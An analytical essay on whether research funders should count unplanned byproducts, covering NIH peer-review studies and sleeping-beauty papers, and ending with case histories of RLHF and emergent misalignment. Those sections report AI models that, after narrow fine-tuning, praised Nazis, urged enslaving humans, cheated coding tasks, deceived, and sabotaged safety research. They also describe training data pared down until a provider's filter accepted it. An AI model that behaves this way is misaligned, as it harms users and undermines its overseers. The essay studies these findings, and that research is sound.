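Suppose a funder supports 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of producing a byproduct, and one project's success doesn't affect another's chances. The probability that none produces a byproduct is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the funder has about an 88% chance of at least one byproduct and can expect two on average. The funder can be fairly confident that the portfolio will produce a byproduct, but this calculation gives no reason to prefer one project over another.

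Projects in the same field are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same ideas and tools. Suppose all 20 projects use a new technique that has a 50% chance of being useful elsewhere. If it is, each project has a 20% chance of producing a byproduct, and if it isn't, none will. Each project's overall chance is still 10%, and the funder can still expect two byproducts on average. But the chance of getting at least one falls from 88% to 49%, because there is a 50% chance that no project can produce one. Similar projects may also find the same thing, and five teams that develop the same method produce only one byproduct between them.

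The prediction is even less useful if a few byproducts are worth far more than the rest. Suppose 99 out of every 100 byproducts are worth £100,000 and the other is worth £100 million. The average is then about £1.1 million, so the two byproducts expected from 20 projects have an expected value of about £2.2 million. But if the projects are independent, there is only a 2% chance that they produce a £100 million byproduct. If they don't, their byproducts are worth about £200,000 in total on average, less than a tenth of the expected value. A funder with 1,000 such projects would have a 63% chance of getting at least one £100 million byproduct, so a government agency can rely on the average more safely than a small charity can.

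Past results would be a poor guide to that average. If an evaluator looked at 50 earlier byproducts, there would be a 60% chance that none was large. In that case the evaluator would estimate the average at £100,000, which is far too low. If exactly one was large, the estimate would be £2.1 million, nearly twice the true value.

Real research results are lopsided too, at least when measured by citations. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 NIH grants. Papers from the median grant had 116 citations in total, but the average per grant was 291, because a small number of grants led to papers with thousands.

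### How well reviewers pick projects

Reviewers can judge a project's intended results from a written plan, but they have nothing comparable for its byproducts. They are therefore probably no better at predicting which projects will produce byproducts than at predicting which will achieve their intended results. NIH's committees give applications percentile scores from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), which economists can compare with what happened later.

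Li and Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps researchers publish more. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even among researchers with similar publications, earlier grants and institutions. The reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. They were best at spotting exceptional work, since the same 10-point difference was associated with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents.

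A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in the grants' productivity. Grants in the top half by citations had an average score of 9.2, against 9.9 for those in the bottom half. In a random pair with one grant from each half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

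The range of scores explains part of the disagreement. Fang and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the grants, including the weakest, which are the easiest to tell apart from the best.

Li and Agha measured average differences, while Fang and colleagues examined how reliably a score separates one good grant from another. Fang's team estimated that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would have 96 more than one at the 15th. That difference is large relative to the average of 291 citations, but the standard deviation across all the grants was 574, so other influences will often outweigh it when a funder compares two grants. A funder choosing thousands of grants would still gain from using the scores.

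Fang and colleagues also suspected that changes over time explained some of the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tougher competition meant that applicants needed better scores to win. Newer grants would therefore have had better scores and more citations even if the reviewers had been guessing. Li and Agha had allowed for this by comparing grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and better scores still went with more citations. So the reviewers' judgement had some predictive value, but too little to rank good proposals reliably. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications, and that NIH could then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

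About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's study had scores worse than 50, and NIH officials had made an exception to fund them. These grants led to more citations than expected from their scores. Perhaps the officials saw something the committees had missed, although these grants are few and unusual.

Both teams counted every citation, whether or not the result was planned, so their findings can't show whether reviewers can foresee unplanned value at all.

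### Are reviewers too cautious?

A funder who wanted byproducts might look for researchers willing to follow a surprising result into a new subject. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found signs that NIH makes it harder for researchers to do this. They examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which ended with the grant being renewed. No single measure captures risk in science, so they used four and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each.

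| Type of risk | How they measured it | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | The gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's work but ignore the older work it cites | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | The share of topic combinations that the researcher had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
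| Standing out | The share of topic combinations absent from other grants in the same institute, committee and year | 4.0 points lower |

Pivoting most closely resembles what a byproduct requires, because pursuing an unexpected finding often means leaving familiar subjects. The penalty for pivoting was about the same size for researchers whose original proposals had included a change of subject. Yet NIH was more likely to renew grants on topics that were new to biomedicine as a whole. Reviewers seem to doubt researchers who are new to a subject, even though they welcome new subjects.

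Some caution makes sense, since risky projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether NIH was too cautious by looking at what the renewed grants went on to produce. Patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, which suggests that those grants had to meet a higher standard to win renewal. One of the four measures gave the opposite result after they adjusted for the grant's productivity before renewal. The comparison also covers all the renewed grants, although the borderline ones would be the best test of the standard. The penalty for risk was larger for new researchers and for novel topics, where reviewers have the least evidence that a risky idea will fail.

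Azoulay and Greenblatt call these findings associations. They inferred how risky a project was from its published results. They also couldn't see who had applied for renewal, so some researchers who changed subject may have moved to a different grant by choice.

### From promising finding to treatment

Scientists are also often wrong about the uses of their own discoveries. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly stated that their findings could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of these ideas in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had produced a favourable result. Only five were in licensed use. In *Materializing research promises*, a commentary on his team's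 study, Ioannidis adds that just one of the five had a major effect on medical practice.

Ioannidis suggests that such results reflect scientists claiming too much too early, though people often blame a failure to turn good science into treatments. Biologists in the 1980s typically studied one or a few biological pathways at a time, and most common diseases turned out to involve many more. Authors also have an incentive to be optimistic, because a possible cure makes a paper more attractive to journals and funders.

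The strongest predictor of a clinical trial was whether a company had been involved in the original research. Ideas reached human testing about eight times faster if the paper had an author from industry, although the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 19. Ioannidis concludes that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the start and seldom pick up ideas from independent scientists. Companies may also be good at choosing promising ideas, and they have the money to test them.

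The study checked only the use that each article had promised, so if a finding failed as a treatment but helped someone explain a different disease, it counted as a failure. The figure of five in 101 measures how often scientists' predictions came true within about 20 years, and the findings may have been more useful than it indicates. But it is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that relies on researchers' own account of what their work might lead to.

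### Papers that wait decades for recognition

Twenty years may also be too short for a fair test. Citation researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes influential. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for such papers among 22 million from the natural and social sciences, some more than a century old.

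Earlier researchers had chosen their own cut-offs for how long a paper had to sleep and how many citations it then needed. Ke and colleagues gave every paper a score, B, that needs no cut-off. They drew a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far it fell below that line each year:

B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from the year of publication to the best year

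Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Dividing by cₜ gives more weight to years with few citations. Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then receives 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. A paper whose yearly citations rose by two each year until they reached 20 would have a B of 0.

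Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Most papers scored low, but scores ranged continuously up to more than 11,000. The top 1% scored about 33 or higher, so the imaginary paper with a score of 90 would be among them. They call the phenomenon "not exceptional" in the sense that it comes in every degree, but most papers still never have a late revival.

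Many of these papers became important outside their own field. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In 1977, for instance, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the social network of a small group that was splitting up. Few people cited his paper until network scientists began using his data to test methods for finding communities in networks.

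Someone who asked only specialists in the original field would miss much of this value. Three of the 15 highest-scoring papers appeared in *Physical Review*, but they did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from a set of physics journals. Most of the interest in them probably came from outside physics.

A strong reputation did not guarantee early recognition. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics was incomplete, but citations of their paper began to rise sharply only in 1994.

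Early citations are a poor guide to later ones for papers whose recognition is delayed. Standard models assume that a paper attracts citations soon after publication or never attracts many. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping them in order of time, no paper scored above 30 on their measure of delayed recognition. With the actual citations, at least one paper scored more than 1,700.

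Late revivals may also come in groups. Of the 15 papers with the highest scores, 13 were revived between 1994 and 2007, although they had been published between 1901 and 1958. In physics, papers on the same topic tended to be revived together. A new field, or a database that makes old papers easier to find, can increase the value of many forgotten results at once. This is another reason to doubt that the projects in a portfolio succeed independently of one another.

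The claim that a failed programme's value will eventually become clear gets less plausible with time, at least for work that almost nobody cites. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises an earlier finding that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the less likely it is to be widely cited later, and that this chance falls quickly. The length of the wait matters less if the paper has been receiving a few citations all along. Similarly, the promising medical ideas that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later.

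### Uses that inventors did not foresee

Even a working invention can be hard to value. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), an essay by the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg, describes technologies whose main uses surprised the people who knew them best. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light waves had never been important in communications. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages, and did not think of broadcasting. *The New York Times* reported the invention of the transistor in a column of radio news and suggested that the device might improve hearing aids.

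Rosenberg thinks such mistakes are easier to understand if we remember how the inventions started out. Around 1949 the president of IBM rejected the idea of a large market for computers. The first electronic computer had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, so he was arguably right about the machine that existed. He failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and faster computers would become. Experts can make the same mistake about purely technical questions. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

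The value of many inventions also depends on others that don't exist yet. The laser was no use for telephone calls until engineers could send its light through optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre cable, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. The Bell lawyers would have had to predict the fibre too in order to see the laser's value.

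In medicine, people have discovered some uses of drugs only through experience. Drug companies introduced beta blockers for two heart conditions, and doctors now use them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. Most of the new uses emerged after doctors had started giving the drugs to heart patients.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal and says he deliberately chose many of the century's most important innovations. He also notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, so a sceptic who dismissed every new idea would usually have been right. But the cases do show that failing to foresee the value of a single innovation can be an enormous oversight.

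In Rosenberg's view, people trying to predict unplanned value often face ignorance rather than ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows the odds of a die roll, but the inventors of the laser had no useful odds for its future uses. An essay on the website OpenMind applies this to research budgets. A government can know that science is likely to bring unexpected benefits without knowing how much to spend on it or how to divide the money among fields.

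The same problem affects even the easiest of the four predictions. The 88% chance in the portfolio example depends on each project having a 10% chance of a byproduct. If the real figure were 1%, the chance of at least one byproduct from 20 projects would be only 18%. Nobody has measured this rate for projects that miss their goals, so a funder with 20 projects cannot be sure whether the chance is closer to 88% or 18%.

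### Predicting impact with machine learning

In *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, Zhuang and Acuna (2019) tested whether unusual projects have more influence, using 170,000 NIH and NSF grants and 920,000 papers that came from them. Their program identified which mixtures of topics were common in grant summaries from the previous two years, then gave each new grant a novelty score from 0 (a typical mixture) to 1 (a very unusual one).

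The most novel tenth of grants were more likely than the rest to lead to papers among the top 10% by citations. Zhuang and Acuna also used the score to estimate the difference in citations, controlling for the award's size, the number and experience of its lead researchers, and the journal's prestige. They estimated that a paper from a completely novel NIH grant would have about 17 more citations than one from a completely typical NIH grant. For NSF grants, the difference was about 47. They take this as evidence that agencies are right to favour novelty. But unusual topics may be more common in fast-growing fields, where every paper gets more citations.

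The predictions for individual papers were poor. Together, the factors explained 10% of the variation in citations for NIH papers and 13% for NSF papers. The typical error for an NIH paper was about 116 citations, nearly seven times the estimated effect of novelty.

Even these figures are too favourable as a test of forecasting, because the calculation uses information from after the date of the forecast, a problem called leakage. The novelty score does not have this problem, since the program used only the grant's summary and earlier grants. But the full calculation also includes the journal's prestige and the year of publication, which nobody knows when an agency awards the money. A forecast based only on information available at the time would explain less of the variation.

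Zhuang and Acuna did not test whether a novel grant was more likely to be useful outside its intended field. The NIH study of unexpected categories addressed a closer question, whether a grant's papers entered a new category, but the features of the grant explained less than a tenth of the variation. The study also included no predictions of how valuable those papers would be.

A language model could read a whole proposal and might find connections to distant fields. But because it learns from an enormous collection of text, it is also much harder to protect from leakage. A current model asked whether a project from 1990 would turn out to be important may have learned the answer from later articles. Testers can avoid this by asking only about research more recent than the model's training data. That works when results arrive within a few months, but a byproduct may take decades. To test whether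 a model can predict byproducts, researchers could train it only on documents from before 1980, say, and ask it which projects of that time would prove useful in other fields.

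## Which alignment results were unplanned, and how far do the precedents apply?

Some alignment researchers have described what they were trying to do when they made their best-known discoveries, so we can check how unplanned those results were. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a commercially valuable byproduct. Emergent misalignment, the 2025 finding that narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, depended much more on luck than RLHF did.

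### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well for a game that keeps score, but it is much harder to write a reliable reward formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the program learn the reward from people's judgements instead.

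Their method runs three processes at the same time. The program acts, which produces video clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. The first program trains on the rewards this model predicts, so people have to judge only a small sample of what it does.

The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip and adds the numbers up. It then converts the totals for two clips, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

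P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison and 30 minutes to five hours per task. They judged less than 1% of what the program did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

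Other researchers had been publishing work on learning from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much more complex tasks.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that he tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, while at OpenAI, but the prototype did not look promising. By his account, a larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project with language models in 2019. A second project made the method seem ready for commercial use, and some of the team began to apply it to products.

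*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3. People compared different answers to the same requests, and OpenAI used their preferences as the reward in further training. InstructGPT followed instructions more reliably than GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

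Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a critical history of this period in *What just happened?* (2026). He traces ChatGPT to InstructGPT and to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. Several alignment researchers joined the WebGPT project, apparently because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Irving moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that contributed to Google's Gemini models. Anthropic also used RLHF on the predecessors of its Claude models and presented the work as alignment research.

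Human judgement is now only one of several sources of reward. Anthropic had AI systems supply some of the feedback in a method it calls constitutional AI. For coding, companies can check automatically whether a program works. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the summer of 2026, the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes such automatic scoring as part of Anthropic's standard training for coding models.

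### How much of this did the researchers foresee?

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites a safety motive: concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values. It says that being able to communicate people's real goals to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. The introduction also says that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". So Christiano and colleagues expected the method to make AI more useful as well as safer, although they did not predict a popular chatbot.

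Even Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in remarks that Ngo quotes that he had not expected RLHF to work on Sparrow because it "seemed too easy".

Christiano saw RLHF as the first step in a longer plan. People can't reliably reward good work if they can't recognise it, so he wanted to develop methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Like RLHF, these methods involve learning from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought learning from human judgements was impractical. He hoped a working example would persuade them to take the harder problems seriously.

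RLHF was therefore a planned tool that turned out to be worth far more to companies than anyone had expected. It fits quite well into the "expected by-product" category from the survey of inventors in the United States and Japan.

It is also too early to call RLHF the legacy of a failed agenda. Ngo says the method was supposed to lead to a "next thing" that, roughly speaking, never came. Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that some of the later methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, but he thought they had begun to work. Progress since then has reassured some researchers, although Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that some of the biggest problems remain.

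### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano thinks RLHF research had only a small effect on AI progress. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He also expects alignment researchers to contribute only a small part of AI progress, because there are few of them and most are not trying to make AI more powerful. His "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

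Critics think Christiano underestimates ChatGPT's importance. Oliver Habryka, whose arguments Ngo endorses, estimated in the discussion of Christiano's post that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. He put total annual investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so this would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure. He guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his figures would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

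Christiano and Ngo disagree mainly about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thinks a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same reception. Ngo replies that OpenAI's human judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. This is strong evidence against Christiano's view if the larger model had been trained on example answers, as Ngo says it was. If it was the original GPT-3, the comparison shows only that some kind of further training helps. Ngo also points to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which gave bizarre and hostile answers and, he says, had no RLHF, but Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

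It is also uncertain whether anyone else would have developed RLHF soon. The earlier papers on human feedback suggest that someone would have. But according to Ngo's history, people worried about AI safety led the early work at all three companies, and several of them had worked together. The three projects therefore can't count as independent discoveries, unlike the isolation of progesterone by four groups in 1934. If those few people had chosen other problems, the delay might have been longer than Christiano supposes.

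### The discovery of emergent misalignment

The discovery of emergent misalignment began with a failed experiment. In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were testing whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They had trained a model on examples of people choosing risky gambles over safe ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data contained no words like "risk".

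The team also wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code would recognise that it did so. But OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training data, and the team set the experiment aside. According to Jan Betley's *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, the team later finished a paper on the models' self-knowledge but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. Betley returned to the insecure code and removed the most suspicious examples until the rest passed the checks.

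While trying out the trained model, Betley asked how well aligned it was with human values. The experiment was about code, and he does not know why he asked. The model rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. According to Quanta Magazine, it gave itself 40 out of 100 for alignment and 15 out of 100 for the security of its code. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist married to Betley, suggested checking whether it really was misaligned by asking for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, and eventually got a clearly malicious answer.

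Betley thinks the team was very lucky. The training file had 6,000 examples, and the effect would have been very weak with 2,000, so they might have missed it if they had been forced to remove more examples. The final version of their question about humans and AI gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Betley doesn't remember the wording he first used, but he is sure he didn't ask anything like 100 times.

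Preparation also helped, because the team had already seen models describe their own habits accurately, so they had reason to take the low score seriously. Sztyber-Betley suggested the test that led to the discovery. These are examples of the theory-led and network-emergent mechanisms that Yaqub described. Betley wonders how many other researchers have come close to something interesting and missed it.

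### What the experiments found

The team trained several models on the 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary request for code with an answer that had a security flaw nobody pointed out. After this training, GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice to bored people. Quanta Magazine reports that the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

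Other versions of the training data helped to identify the cause. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours that the misalignment disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to come from training the model to deceive a user, rather than from exposure to bad code. This may also explain why weaker models showed less misalignment, since they may not understand that an unannounced flaw could harm someone.

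Evans does not know of any theory that predicted the result. In a small survey, the team asked people what they expected without revealing the result, and the respondents did not foresee it.

Researchers have since produced the effect in many other ways. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this kind of data had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that a very small adjustment to a model could be enough. Evans reported in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. It also appeared in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences, so it does not require RLHF.

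In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They suggested that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that narrow training can strengthen a malicious one. They found that further training could reverse the change.

Anthropic made the experiment more realistic by training a model on coding tasks, some of which had loopholes that let it score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in other situations and tried to sabotage safety research when researchers used it in a real codebase. Evans says that researchers later found some unintended misalignment in models that Anthropic had trained to answer harmful requests for internal testing.

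The explanation is still incomplete. Evans thinks a model may learn to be a generally malicious assistant more easily than one that is malicious only when writing code, because its original training text contains few characters of the second kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers might be able to anticipate some of the misalignment.

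### Where the two cases fit

Emergent misalignment is a Walpolian discovery, since the team was investigating one problem and found something important about another. But its main use so far has been in alignment research. Someone who funded Truthful AI to make AI safer got more of what they paid for, and the team's original work on self-knowledge succeeded too. The case is therefore good evidence that alignment projects can produce surprises, but it is of little use for predicting what a failed agenda would leave to the rest of the world.

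RLHF has benefited hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't fit any of Yaqub's four types of serendipity, because the researchers found roughly what they were looking for by roughly the route they had planned, and only the size of the commercial benefit was a surprise.

Another candidate is the truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. Truth probes might help companies catch factual errors as well as deception. Power-seeking theorems, which show that most goals favour keeping options open in some mathematical models of decision-making, could also interest people who study planning outside alignment. Causal influence diagrams help alignment researchers work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, and other researchers can use them to study unfairness in automated decisions.

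A handful of examples cannot show how often alignment agendas produce byproducts. That would require a full list of agendas and what came of each. Without one, any estimate has to start from the historical precedents and be adjusted for four differences between them and alignment research.

### Byproducts that make AI more capable

A byproduct of alignment research can make it harder to align AI. If it makes AI more useful, it may attract money that companies spend on building more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Better chips and cancer drugs did not hinder the programmes that produced them in this way.

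If a byproduct brings powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, a field of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers loses 6 to 23 researcher-years of work. With Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks, the loss is 46 to 92 researcher-years. The estimate of 300 researchers is cited in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from around 2023. The true loss could be several times larger, because the lost weeks are the last ones before powerful AI arrives, when the field may have many more people.

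Some byproducts could make up for this drawback. Christiano argues that RLHF let researchers study realistic failures, such as models that mislead the people who rate them. He also thinks that if nobody had used it, people would have underestimated what AI could do, and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught up. Ngo rejects this second argument because he thinks technical progress usually builds on earlier progress, so starting sooner tends to bring everything forward. He adds that people worried about AI safety have found similar reasons to speed up almost everything that AI development depends on.

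The same counterfactual has to apply to the benefits and the harm. If companies would have developed RLHF a year later without alignment researchers, the researchers can take credit for one year of its benefits, but they are also responsible for the harm of having it a year early. A defender of alignment research can't claim the full value of ChatGPT as a byproduct and then dismiss the harm because someone else would have built it.

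This difference lowers the estimate and could make the net value of some byproducts negative. It matters most for methods that improve products. Ngo expects the next example to be research on helping people grade work they can't easily check, because companies could use the grades to train more capable models. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his similar concern about building automated alignment researchers, which would probably be good at other AI research too. Findings about how models fail, such as emergent misalignment, seem much less likely to speed up AI development, although someone could use them to deliberately make a model malicious.

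### Less time for byproducts to pay off

Many of the historical byproducts took a long time to become useful. Much of the science in TRACES and Project Hindsight took about a decade or longer to be used in a finished technology. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, range from a few years to several decades. A byproduct that becomes useful only after transformative AI arrives can't help people prepare for it, and may lose much of its other value if AI systems can by then make the same discovery easily.

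Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 15 or 40 years. A byproduct that takes 20 years to become useful would be ready before transformative AI in only one of the three cases, while one that takes three years would be ready in all of them. A funder who expects transformative AI sooner should discount slow byproducts more.

The two alignment cases were relatively fast. RLHF took about five years to get from simulated robots to InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Other teams reproduced and extended the work on emergent misalignment within about four months of its publication in February 2025. Software needs no factory or clinical trial, and many people can repeat an experiment on a language model at little cost. But we are also most likely to know about the fast cases, since any alignment byproduct that will take 20 years to become useful is still obscure.

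Short forecasts therefore lower the estimate sharply for theoretical work whose uses may take decades to appear, but much less for methods and experiments that researchers can try on current models.

### A small, young field

Machine learning as a whole had at least 100,000 people, compared with the estimated 300 safety researchers, according to the same essay. Both numbers are rough and several years old. If alignment researchers were as likely as anyone else in machine learning to produce a widely useful result, they would account for about 0.3% of such results. This supports Christiano's argument that alignment research should contribute only a little to general progress in AI. RLHF is a reason to doubt relying on the average, because a few well-placed people had a much larger effect than their numbers would suggest.

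A young field may also have more to discover, as Cowan and Foray suggested of new military technologies. Emergent misalignment fits this idea, since a small team using a standard training service and a few thousand examples found something basic that no one had predicted. Similar discoveries may become rarer once researchers have tried the obvious experiments.

It is harder to say how the field's size affects when others would have made the same discovery. Before 2025, few people were asking models trained on bad code about their values, so without Truthful AI the discovery might have come some time later. But far more people work in machine learning as a whole, and they would probably have noticed something similar while training models on tasks with loopholes. For a method with an obvious commercial use, the delay would probably have been shorter.

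Alignment research is a small field, so a funder should expect fewer byproducts in total, though the field's youth may raise the number per project. Neither effect is understood well enough to quantify, and the field has had little time to produce the failures that the argument from byproducts is about. The range of reasonable estimates should therefore be wider than for medicine or space research.

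### When the funder is also the user

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic employed the people who developed RLHF for language models, and they sell the resulting chatbots. This removes some of the obstacles that kept other programmes' results from being used. Few people outside Japan could run the Fifth Generation project's software, and promising medical ideas reached human testing much faster when a company had been involved from the start. An alignment researcher at an AI company can give a method directly to the people who train its models. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, as Irving did when he moved to DeepMind.

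The arrangement raises the chance that someone will use a byproduct, and soon, but it reduces the share of the value due to the alignment budget. A company that needs a chatbot to follow instructions has good reason to pay for that research whether or not anyone calls it alignment. Ngo writes that "very little" distinguishes OpenAI's early work on RLHF from what a farsighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done. If he is right, ordinary product development would have produced much of the benefit anyway.

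Companies also have the strongest reason to adopt results that improve their products, and these are the most likely to speed up AI. A count of byproducts that companies have adopted would therefore include many of the harmful ones and leave out useful safety research that no company could sell.

A charity or government should give commercially useful byproducts less weight than a company would, because the company could have paid for them itself. Findings like emergent misalignment are a better reason for outside funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on that discovery, but a nonprofit ran the original experiment, and a company would have had little commercial reason to train a model on insecure code and then ask about its values.

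## How much should expected byproducts count when choosing alignment research?

A funder choosing between alignment agendas can put byproducts into the same sum as the main goal. The value of an agenda is then:

V = pS + (1 − d)B − H

Here p is the chance that the agenda reaches its main goal, and S is the value of success. B is the expected value of the byproducts, and d is the share of that value that others would soon have produced anyway. H is the expected harm, such as harm from byproducts that speed up AI, excluding harm that others would soon have caused anyway.

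### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two agendas cost the same and success in either is worth 100 units. Agenda A has a 2% chance of success and agenda B has a 1.5% chance, so the expected values of their main goals are 2 and 1.5 units. The funder expects byproducts worth 1 unit from A and 2 from B, and no harm from either.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | 2.0 | 1.5 |
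| Byproducts, counted in full | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **3.5** |
| Byproducts, if 60% would have come anyway | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Total after this discount** | **2.4** | **2.3** |

Agenda B leads if the byproducts count in full. The two agendas tie if 50% of the byproducts' value would have come anyway, and Agenda A leads if 60% would have. A funder would rarely know the share that precisely. Christiano and Ngo still disagree about how much difference RLHF made, years after companies adopted it.

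Suppose that every alignment agenda also produces byproducts worth another 5 units, because clever people are doing experiments. Without the discount, the totals become 8 and 8.5, and B still leads by 0.5. A byproduct rate that all agendas share cancels out of any comparison between them. It matters only when the funder compares alignment research with something else, such as buying malaria nets. Citing penicillin or radio astronomy to defend a particular agenda shows at most that the shared rate is above zero.

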